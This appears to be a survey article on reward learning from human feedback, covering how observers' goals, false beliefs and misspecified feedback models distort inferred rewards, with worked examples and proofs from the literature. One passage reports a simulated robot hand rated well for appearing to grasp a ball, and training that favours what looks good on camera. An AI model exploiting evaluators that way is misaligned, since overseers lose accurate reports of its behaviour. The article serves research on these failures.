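# When the human observer's internal model differs from the true reward: effects on learning from human feedback

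## How an observer's internal model enters reward learning

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that work out what an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, should aim for from how people respond to its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody must first write the reward as a formula. Nobody knows how to do this for many tasks, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. They instead showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers.

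Learning from human feedback treats each answer as evidence about the goal. The observer, the person who watches the agent, answers from an internal model: what they want, how they think the world works, what they think the agent can do, and what they believe they just saw. If part of that model is wrong, the answer reflects the error as well as the preference. The learner, the algorithm that infers the reward function, receives only the answer.

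### A robot near a cliff

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) use the example of a car that can reach its goal by a short path along the edge of a cliff or by a long path well away from it. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, built an online game on the same idea, in which an elf crosses a grid full of holes to fetch a cookie.

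The state is the robot's situation at one moment, here mainly its position. An action is a move. The dynamics determine the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The elf game has two versions of the dynamics. On stable ground, every step lands where the elf intended, while on slippery ground, an elf on a tile next to a hole has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it. The reward function assigns a number to each transition, here −1 for a step, +10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. The return is the sum of those numbers over a run, often with a discount that shrinks later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The states, actions, dynamics and reward function together form a Markov decision process, and the policy is how the agent acts in it.

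Shaheen and colleagues kept the three reward numbers the same on both kinds of ground, but the best route still changed. A preference for a route is therefore evidence about reward only when combined with an assumption about the ground. The standard assumption, which they note is often left unstated, is that the observer and the learner have the same model of the dynamics.

### From choices to a reward function

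In reward learning from comparisons, the observer sees two segments, or stretches of behaviour, and picks one. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. The usual feedback model, meaning the learner's assumption about how people turn rewards and beliefs into answers, is the Boltzmann model over partial returns:

P(observer picks A over B) = exp(β·G(A)) / [exp(β·G(A)) + exp(β·G(B))]

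Here G(A) and G(B) are the partial returns, and β sets how reliably the observer picks the better segment. At β = 0 the observer chooses at random, and as β grows the observer picks the segment with the higher return almost every time. For a given β, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two returns. With β = 1, the observer has a 73% chance of picking the better segment when its return is one point higher and an 88% chance when it is two points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave β out, because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing β. They also found that nearly all the recent work they surveyed used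 partial return.

The learner then fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. If observers compare one pair of segments a hundred times and pick the long path 88 times, the fit (with β = 1) gives the long path a partial return about two points higher. In practice, a neural network fits thousands of different pairs at once in the same way. The more often people choose a segment over another, the more reward the fit gives it relative to the other, regardless of why they chose it.

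More data does not necessarily help. With some types of feedback, several reward functions fit every choice the observer could make equally well, including functions that lead to different behaviour. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited feedback could single it out. Knox and colleagues treat two functions as the same for this purpose if they lead to equivalent behaviour.

The formula allows only for random mistakes. Christiano and colleagues added a further 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people slip up even when one clip is obviously better. A false belief, however, produces consistent errors. An observer who thinks a firm ledge is slippery will keep picking the long path, and each answer reinforces the learner's wrong estimate of the reward. Changing β does not fix this, because if the short path has the higher partial return, the formula gives it at least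 a 50% chance of being chosen for every β of zero or more. The learner can fit an observer who mostly picks the long path only by changing the reward.

β still does useful work. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, a 2022 study of that parameter, found in simulations and with real users that fitting β to people, instead of leaving it at a default, improved the inferred reward, and that a fitted β could approximate many known systematic biases. Shaheen and colleagues object to folding all human error into one rationality parameter. Both points can stand. A low β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from each choice, which limits the damage, but it holds no information about which way the choices lean.

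Economists and psychologists know the Boltzmann model as the Luce–Shepard choice rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists further justifications for it, including one that assumes people must spend energy to find out which option is best. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the model beyond comparisons by treating other feedback, such as a spoken description, as a choice from a set of options, each of which maps onto robot behaviour. Critics mostly accept that people's choices are noisy but argue that noise alone doesn't explain them. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that a realistic model has to vary with the person and the context and change over time.

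### Goals, beliefs and the learner's assumptions

In the cliff example, suppose the ground is firm, the robot is competent and its designer wants speed. Three observers all pick the long path, so their recorded choices are identical, but their reasons differ. One likes watching the robot wander through the meadow, another thinks the ledge will crumble, and the third thinks the robot is clumsy.

The meadow-lover and the designer have different goals. The observer's reward, which is what this person wants from the agent, differs from the true reward function, which is what the agent is meant to maximise. This observer's beliefs about the world are correct, so better information about the ledge would not change what they want.

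The other two want what the designer wants but hold false beliefs. The belief about the ledge concerns the dynamics. Shaheen and colleagues describe how people avoid a safe shortcut they think is dangerous, which leads the learner to infer that longer paths are better in themselves. The belief about clumsiness is an ability belief, a view of what the agent will be able to do after training. Ability beliefs can also be too optimistic. In the example from Dandekar and colleagues, an observer who expects flawless driving prefers the cliff path, but the trained car drives imperfectly and may go over the edge.

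An observer can also be wrong about what has already happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and rated it well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that if a learner ignores the observer's limited view, it recovers the return of what the observer saw, and training on that return favours whatever looks good on camera. Lang and Forré propose attributing the feedback to the behaviour the person believed they were watching. Praise for a grasp that never happened would then still be sound evidence that the person wants the hand to grasp the ball.

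Misspecification occurs when the learner's model of feedback differs from the way people really give it. It can do harm even when the observer wants the right thing and believes nothing false. Knox and colleagues show two clips from a task that costs one point per step. Each clip lasts two steps, so each has a partial return of −2, and the Boltzmann model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. One clip contains only good moves and the other only bad ones, and the researchers suspect that most readers will prefer the good moves. Most observers in the cliff example would also prefer the good moves if both clips stopped before the robot arrived. A learner that assumes people judge by partial return must attribute this sensible preference to extra reward inside the clip, perhaps for the ledge itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*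 (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret, the shortfall from the best available actions, and the learner interprets their answers as reward.

People probably confuse false beliefs with misspecification because the two overlap. A learner that assumes the observer's beliefs are accurate is misspecified whenever those beliefs are false. But a learner could in principle model a mistaken observer correctly, which is what Lang and Forré aim for. Observers must also turn what they want into answers to the questions they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) study only this step in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They teach all participants the same reward function, then use training, extra information or a reworded question to change how participants turn it into choices.

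Much of the literature distinguishes less carefully between the sources of error in feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups together evaluators who cannot see everything, evaluators who miss errors in hard tasks, and models that exploit "the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively". That difference could come from the observer's goals, the observer's beliefs or the learner's formula, and the remedies have little in common. Paying the observer who thinks the robot is clumsy more money will not correct that belief if nobody shows them the robot's record, and seeing the record will not change the goals of the observer who loves meadows.

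People explain each other's behavior by preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time, but the standard comparison formula accounts only for preferences. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), subjects saw an agent's route to a place to eat, without being told its tastes or whether its beliefs were accurate. When asked to explain the route, they appealed to preferences and false beliefs more than to inconsistency over time. A computer model that allowed for all these factors gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation as the subjects did.

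### Whose reward is the true one

"True reward" has two meanings, and whether an observer can have the wrong goal depends on which one a study uses.

In many experiments, the true reward is the designer's objective. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, the true reward was the game's built-in score, which they hid from the learner and used to grade the result. The observers were contractors, whose idea of good play could differ from the score. To limit this kind of mismatch in the simulated robot tasks, the researchers removed the standard penalty on large joint torques, because observers cannot see torques in a video.

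Feedback that departs from the designer's reward can help an agent learn. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on contractors' feedback outperformed one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm. The score increases only when the agent passes another car, which it seldom manages by exploring at random. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, which made their feedback easier to learn from.

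In other work, the true reward is whatever the observer wants. Lang and Forré define it as the human evaluator's implicit values. The same Christiano paper also uses this meaning for behaviours with no score, such as a simulated one-legged robot doing backflips. The researchers gave that feedback themselves, so designer and observer were the same people. Under this meaning, the observer's goals cannot differ from the true reward because they define it. Any error must come from false beliefs, misspecification, or too little or too noisy feedback.

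People may not be able to simply state what they want. Lang and Forré give three obstacles: the person may not see everything the agent did, may lack the competence to judge it (their example is whether an attempted proof is correct), and may not have access to their own values as explicit numbers. People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. The true reward is the viewer's own, but the viewer's current estimate of it is wrong, which is best counted as a false belief about oneself.

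*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) criticizes reward learning in general for not specifying whose reward to learn. The same feedback about the same robot can count as an error in one study and as correct in another.

### Unpaid, uninformed and inexperienced observers

Most people who watch a machine at work have no stake in its performance, no briefing and no experience of the task. Researchers often give observers all three at once. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tied observers' pay to the agent's earnings, told them what each event was worth and let them practise first. The analysis below of how such studies work matches each of these three gaps to a kind of error. None of the studies measured this matching, though later experiments test parts of it.

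An unpaid observer may have no stake in the outcome. Where the true reward belongs to the designer, an observer without a stake has no particular reason to want it maximised and may prefer whatever is amusing or finishes the session soonest, so the two differ in their goals. Pay is only a rough guide to whether an observer has a stake. A contractor on an hourly wage earns the same whichever path the robot takes, while the unpaid owner of a robot vacuum cares a great deal whether it falls down the stairs. An observer without a stake may also be less attentive, which adds random error, the one kind of error the Boltzmann model can handle.

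An uninformed observer does not know what the true reward includes. They may sincerely want the robot to do well without knowing that the designer penalizes every step. They then judge by a standard of their own, which looks like a difference in goals even though the cause is ignorance and a sentence of instruction might correct it. Christiano and colleagues needed to give such instructions even for simple simulated robots. For the one-legged hopper, contractors had to put movement to the right first and use height only to break ties, a rule that few people would guess from the video. If the true reward is the observer's own, the observer cannot be uninformed in this sense.

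Inexperienced observers lack an accurate picture of how the task works, which leads mainly to false beliefs about things like how firm the ledge is, how well the robot steers, or what a confusing clip showed. The Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it because, according to their instructions, it is "often hard to tell what the game is about" from short clips. Five minutes may not always have been enough. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were hard to evaluate.

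Inexperience can also make the feedback model wrong. Knox and colleagues prefer an alternative to partial return that assumes people recognise good decisions when they see them, but they concede that this holds less well when the observer lacks expertise. Observers also gain experience, so early and late feedback from the same person can reflect different internal models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann formula does not model learning. They study a person who acts rather than one who watches, and how much a learning algorithm can recover depends on how that person improves. If the algorithm can assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can find the best action by copying the person's latest one, but no algorithm can guarantee to recover how much reward each action carries. An algorithm can recover these rewards if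 their total is known, the person follows the Boltzmann formula throughout, and the person's own estimate of the reward converges to the truth fast enough.

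## Proofs about false beliefs on how the world works

Putting numbers on the cliff example shows how far a false fear of the ledge can distort the inferred reward. Suppose that reaching the goal pays 10 and each step costs 1. The shortcut along the ledge takes 4 steps and returns 6, while the detour takes 8 steps and returns 2. The observer compares the two planned routes before the robot has moved. This person knows the rewards and wants what the designer wants, but wrongly gives the shortcut a 10% chance of a fall that makes the return −100. The observer therefore values the shortcut at

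0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−100) = −4.6

and prefers the detour, worth 2, by 6.6 points. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that such a person picks the detour about 999 times in 1,000.

The learner assumes that the observer knows the ground is firm. Both routes reach the goal, so the 10 points cancel and the routes differ only by the detour's four extra steps. If r is the reward per step, the learner solves 4r = 6.6 and gets r = +1.65, but the true value is −1. The inferred reward favors longer paths, so an agent trained on it would do best by taking as many steps as the rules allow.

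Even a mild false belief can flip the sign of the inferred reward. If the observer puts the chance of a fall at p, the same calculation gives an inferred reward per step of r = −1 + 26.5p, which turns positive at just under 4%. The threshold is this low because the penalty for a fall is so large that even a small chance of one outweighs saving four steps. Below it, the observer still favors the shortcut, and the learner only underestimates the penalty for each step.

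A learner with a more flexible reward function could explain the choice differently. It could keep the reward for each step at −1 and attach a penalty of 10.6 to the ledge, which also makes the shortcut worth −4.6. The agent would then take the detour, as the observer asked, and lose 4 points each time. On a map where the ledge is the only way to the goal, the agent would stay put if staying carried no penalty.

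### Why more answers do not settle the matter

Asking the same question another thousand times only makes the figure of 6.6 more precise. Asking different questions can rule out some explanations of the observer's choices. If the observer compares two routes through the meadow and picks the shorter one, the learner can rule out a general preference for long paths. But it still can't tell whether the observer dislikes the ledge or thinks it will crumble.

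Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is much more general. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function by watching a person act, and the true reward is that person's own. They split the person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. The algorithm must infer both from the behaviour. They give it both a perfect model of the environment and the action the person would take in every state, so there is no further behaviour to collect.

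Even then, every possible reward function fits the person's behaviour. The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour the person showed. Depending on the planner, someone who takes the detour might want speed, want to fall off the cliff, or want nothing at all. An agent acting on the person's behalf could therefore serve them badly. Whatever the agent does, there is a reward function it cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

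Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations, the usual way to exclude implausible ones, doesn't exclude a planner that ignores the reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. If a pair fits a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. A few more lines of code can then turn the behaviour into an empty explanation. One such explanation has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that produces the behaviour regardless. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. These explanations are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one that fits.

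A similar trick reverses the preferences. Negating the reward, and negating it again inside the planner, leaves the behaviour the same. That behaviour therefore fits both a person who wants to avoid falls and plans well and a person who wants to fall and plans as badly as possible. The two minus signs add almost no code, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

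Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones. They argue that a sensible account has to quantify every bias, and that people disagree, across cultures and even with their earlier selves, about what counts as rational. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a problem for the learner. The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, but only if they already knew that answer.

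People often agree when they guess what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. A learner also needs some to get around the theorem. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann see more promise in a planner that starts out as Boltzmann and then adapts to the person's systematic errors.

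They also suggest looking at how a person reasons, and give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house against Bob and decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confident play as a sign that his hand is even better. She would make the same move in both cases, despite having opposite goals and different beliefs. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation was true, provided they understood what each step meant.

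### Counting the unknowns

False beliefs are a narrower problem than irrationality in general. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that the impossibility proof depends on being free to choose any planner. If the learner assumes that people plan well given what they believe, the planner is fixed and only the reward and the beliefs are unknown. They concede that the answer is still not unique, and that having to learn the beliefs too makes this worse.

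In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) count the unknowns in inferring a person's rewards and beliefs from their policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, a complete policy gives |S|(|A| − 1) known numbers. The discount factor, the rewards and the believed probability of every transition add up to 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns. A grid of 49 squares with four moves therefore has 147 known numbers and 9,752 unknown ones. If the person is assumed to expect every move to end on the same square or a neighbouring one, most of the unknowns are removed, but far more than 147 remain.

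Economists often fill the gap by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, but that assumption fails in the cliff example. They can instead assume that they know the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Given that assumption and some limits on the form of the beliefs, economists can work out from the direction of the serves how the players think each serve affects their chances. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) covers a case in between. In the simplest version of its model, an economist can recover part of what people want, but only certain features of the rest, even when people's beliefs are wrong and unknown.

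Known rewards help because changing them can separate observers who gave identical answers in the original task. In the cliff example, if the prize at the goal rises from 10 to 20 and a fall still brings the return to −100, an observer who dislikes the ledge by a fixed amount still prefers the detour by 6.6 points, because the change adds 10 to both routes. An observer who fears a fall expects to collect the extra 10 on the shortcut only nine times in ten, so that observer's preference for the detour grows to 7.6 points.

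### Learning the beliefs first

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used tasks with known rewards to infer how people believe the world works. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the person acts rather than watches. The algorithm searches for the dynamics under which the person's actions in these tasks would have been close to optimal. It then infers the reward in a new task by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, using the believed dynamics in place of the real ones.

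One practice task is not enough, because if a person always heads for the same target, the algorithm can fit all their behavior with the belief that every action leads straight there. Tasks with different targets rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the inferred beliefs to ones close to reality, in which a person may be wrong about which button does what but imagines only moves that some button really makes. This helped in some cases when a simulated user had the buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere, but the effect was inconsistent when the mix-up varied from place to place.

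Reddy and colleagues tested whether their method helps recover rewards by simulating a user with scrambled buttons on a 7-by-7 grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew what each button did, failed to learn the reward. The same algorithm recovered it accurately when given the learned beliefs. Another method, which learned rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than this. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to find.

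They also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the dynamics that best explained their actions ran slower than the real game. Reddy and colleagues then built an assistant that worked out where a player expected the craft to go and fired the thrusters to take it there. Players landed more often and crashed less, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results are good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that it had found the players' beliefs, because it also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The study did not infer what the players wanted, so the evidence on recovering rewards comes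 only from simulation.

The method requires the real dynamics, a person whose beliefs stay the same and who acts well given those beliefs, and practice tasks in which the person pursues the reward given to the algorithm. Paid, well-briefed players probably meet the last condition. If a volunteer crashed the lander for fun instead, the algorithm would wrongly attribute the crashes to a false belief about gravity.

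Even knowing the person's beliefs exactly would not always be enough to identify the true reward. Rawat and Rust explain that many reward functions produce the same behaviour under one set of dynamics but different behaviour under another. For instance, a learner can give an action a bonus based on where the person expects it to lead, and cancel that bonus with a penalty in that place, without changing what the person does. If the person is wrong about where the action leads, an agent in the real world can collect the bonus, land somewhere else and avoid the penalty. In their grid test, Reddy and colleagues gave each square a single reward regardless of the action, which leaves little room for such bonuses.

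### Learning beliefs and rewards together

Two years earlier, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had stated the full problem, with three unknowns: the person's reward, the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. They reasoned that choices contain information even about moves nobody made. For example, someone who walks around a forest probably knows that it is hard to cross. Their algorithm adjusts all three unknowns together to make the recorded actions and their outcomes as probable as possible.

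In the experiments, however, the person's beliefs matched the real dynamics. Simulated walkers crossed a map made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. The joint method learned more accurate dynamics than methods that estimated them from the recorded moves alone, and it needed fewer demonstrations to predict behaviour well. This supports the idea that people's choices carry information about the dynamics, but it doesn't test false beliefs. If a walker avoided the forest out of a mistaken fear, assuming that their beliefs were correct would bias the learner's model of the real forest towards the walker's false belief.

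The problem of the feared ledge returns when the person's beliefs can differ from reality. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes what happens when an algorithm fits both the reward and the beliefs with no constraint on either. An action could then be explained by a high reward or by the person's excessive optimism about where the action leads, and the algorithm has no way to determine which explanation is right.

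Gong and Zhang let the beliefs be wrong and try to learn them from ratings. Their person is an observer in the full sense, who watches a robot and scores it, and the true reward is the observer's own. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can't grip hardwood and therefore skips the living room. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low score for doing the sensible thing. Their method works as follows:

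1. The robot performs a set of random runs, and the observer rates each one.
2. The algorithm guesses a reward function, as a weight for each feature of a state, and a set of beliefs, as the probabilities the observer gives to each possible result of each action.
3. From this guess it works out how the observer would expect the robot to act, as a probability for each action in each state.
4. It predicts a rating for each run by multiplying the top score by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the robot's actions. With a top score of 5, a run of three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 5 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 2.2, so one baffling move spoils a run.
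5. It compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, shifts towards guesses that predict better and agree with its prior assumptions, and repeats until the guesses settle.

Strictly, the algorithm keeps a whole probability distribution over guesses and adjusts that, a technique called variational inference.

In simulation, Gong and Zhang placed a prize in one corner of a 7-by-7 grid and a penalty in another. One simulated observer believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped. The joint method's learned rewards ended 12.2 units from the true ones. A version of the same method that assumed correct beliefs ended 26.7 units away and had the preferences backwards. An observer who wants the robot at the top of the grid, and thinks "down" will take it there, rates "down" highly. A learner that assumes the observer knows the controls then infers that the prize is at the bottom.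 A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, adapted to ratings, got the direction right but ended 16.4 units away. The test favored the joint method because the simulated observers' ratings were generated as it assumes, from a reward and a belief with random noise.

The user study is more informative, though small. Participants rated a robot that fetches coffee and can carry an umbrella in the rain, which risks spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one. After excluding careless responses, Gong and Zhang had 12 people in each group. They had set the humanoid to spill less, but before watching any runs, participants expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). Participants also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

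The joint method recovered both differences from the ratings alone. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite preference, that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. The mistaken belief came only from the robot's appearance, the kind of cue an inexperienced observer has to rely on. However, the reversal comes from comparing two groups of 12, and both differences in the questionnaire only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.047 and 0.027). The result shows that a reversal can happen with real people, but it doesn't establish how often.

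Gong and Zhang don't need practice tasks with known rewards, but they do assume the real dynamics, the list of features the observer cares about, the rule that turns expectations into ratings, and the general shape of the probable rewards and beliefs. They acknowledge that such assumptions make an answer possible. When two explanations predict the ratings equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior assumptions.

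### When beliefs change

Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay the same, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that other work on modelling imperfect people also treats behaviour as fixed over time. This assumption fits a practised operator better than a newcomer. Gong and Zhang showed each participant only seven runs of the coffee robot, partly to limit how much people learned during the study.

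A change in the person can also help the learner if it knows when the change happens. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this to attention. People first demonstrate a task without guidance and may neglect some of its features. The robot then directs their attention to the features it is unsure about and collects more demonstrations. It assumes that the reward stays the same but that the person's errors differ before and after the guidance, so it doesn't have to conclude that people don't care about the features they neglected at first.

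The same approach could work for beliefs about the ground. A learner could ask the observer to choose a route, show them that the ledge holds, and ask again. An observer who feared a fall should switch to the shortcut, while one who dislikes the ledge should keep to the detour. The comparison is valid only if the demonstration changes the observer's beliefs but not their preferences. In a randomised experiment, Shaheen and colleagues found that instructions about the ground changed people's beliefs and, partly through those beliefs, their feedback.

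## Proofs about what the observer expects to happen next

The observer who feared the ledge compared two complete routes. Most clips stop before the task is over, so the observer also has to imagine the rest. Suppose a robot stands on the second square from the left in a corridor of seven squares, with treasure five steps away on the rightmost square. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10, and each step gives −1. One clip shows the robot taking one step left, and another shows it taking two steps right. The step left has the higher partial return, −1 against −2, only because that clip is shorter. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses a similar treasure hunt to argue that people don't judge clips this way.

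They propose that people judge by bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the last state to the partial return. The value of a state is the total reward the observer expects from there on. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how much the clip loses compared with the best possible play. If G is the partial return, then in a task without chance

bootstrapped return = G + V(last state)

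regret = V\*(first state) − [G + V\*(last state)]

Here V is the observer's own expectation, which may be wrong, and V\* is the return from the best possible play. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues remove luck from the score by adding up how far each action's expected return falls short of the best action's. Buying a lottery ticket can therefore count as a bad choice even if the ticket wins.

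The table shows the scores of the two clips and a third clip for an observer who knows the corridor and expects the robot to go straight to the treasure afterwards.

| Clip | Partial return | Value of last square | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step left from the start | −1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Two steps right from the start | −2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| One step left from the square beside the treasure | −1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

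Bootstrapped return and regret add up to 5 for each of the two clips from the same start, so both measures favor the steps right by two points. They disagree about the third clip, in which the robot makes a bad move but ends up close to the treasure. An observer who judges by bootstrapped return likes this clip best, while one who judges by regret still prefers the two steps right.

There is some evidence that people look ahead. Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game, removed those who had not understood it, and analysed 1,812 choices by the remaining 50. When two clips differed by the same amount in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's prospects more. The regret model also predicted choices modestly better than partial return did. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to people's actual choices was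 about 57%, against 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. Both bootstrapped return and regret depend on where a clip ends, so these results support looking ahead in general more than regret in particular. People's habits may also be changeable, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have tried to train people to judge clips by either partial return or regret.

Knox and colleagues also prove that regret is identifiable and that partial return sometimes isn't. Suppose an agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. An observer who judges by partial return and makes no mistakes ranks a win above the sure thing and the sure thing above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, so these rankings don't determine what the agent should do. An observer who judges by regret would prefer even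 a losing gamble to the sure thing when the prize is 11, but would prefer the sure thing to a losing gamble when the prize is 9.

Random slips can restore some of this information, because people slip more often when two clips are close. But they don't help detect a constant added to the reward for every step, because it changes no comparison between clips of equal length. Such a constant can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1, and the robot in the corridor would then do best never to reach the treasure.

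### When the learner mistakes means for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask what happens when observers look ahead but the learner assumes they don't. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that mistakes this means for an end, concluding that she likes the taste, will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

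In their terms, a learned reward conflates reward and value if it has the form

learned reward = (1 − w) × true reward + w × value

with w, the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number makes no difference. They study this in a task with three states:

- In the common state the agent earns 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
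- The middle state is the means to the goal. It costs 1 per step, and the agent can stay there or move on.
- The goal pays M and sends the agent back to the common state.

The task never ends, and the observer wants the highest average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 103, an agent that always moves on spends, on average, 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns 102 points in 102 steps, or 1 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible policy is to go to the middle state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

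An endless task has no finite total reward, so value here is the reward above or below the best average. If the common state has a value of 0, the middle state has a value of 100 and the goal has a value of 102. The middle state is valuable only because the goal comes next.

Suppose the observer knows all of this and compares single moves from the same state. From the common state, moving to the middle state is 100 points better than staying. From the middle state, moving to the goal is 2 points better than staying. These comparisons are sensible, but a learner that assumes partial return attributes the differences to reward. It concludes that the middle state gives 100 more reward than the common state, and that the goal gives only 2 more than the middle state.

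Theorem 2 in the paper shows that this happens in any task of this kind. If the observer makes unlimited comparisons between single moves from a shared starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The reward of the starting state cancels because both clips contain it, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states that follow. The learner attributes that difference to the rewards of those states. The proof assumes that the learner assigns rewards to states and counts the last state in each clip. If it counted only the starting state, it would give both clips in every pair equal odds of being chosen and learn nothing.

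An agent trained on this reward gets 100 per step for staying in the middle, but only about 2 per step for repeatedly returning to the goal. It therefore stays in the middle, where its true reward is −1 per step. Theorem 3 proves that this worst possible result occurs for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε = 0.01, that threshold is about 1.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if M exceeds 1, so the failure occurs for almost any goal worth pursuing.

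The observer in this proof shares the designer's goal, has no false beliefs and predicts the future correctly. More pay, a better briefing or more experience would not help, because the only error is in the learner's feedback model.

A small amount of conflation can change which policy is best under the learned reward. With the numbers above, staying in the middle becomes the best policy once w passes about 2%, when the learned reward is still 98% true reward. More generally, Theorem 1 shows that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent chooses the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that ε below w/3 and M above 9/w² are sufficient. For a w of 2%, this bound on M is 22,500, far more than the example needs.

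An observer who looks ahead doesn't always mislead the learner this badly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* considers observers who judge by regret and a learner that assumes they judge by partial return. That learner recovers the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. In the three-state task, moving on from the middle would score 0 and staying would score −2, so the agent would keep moving. If the learner recovers these scores exactly, the best policies stay the same. The learner in Theorem 2 can't recover them because it scores states instead of actions, so it can't penalise staying in the middle without also penalising arriving there.

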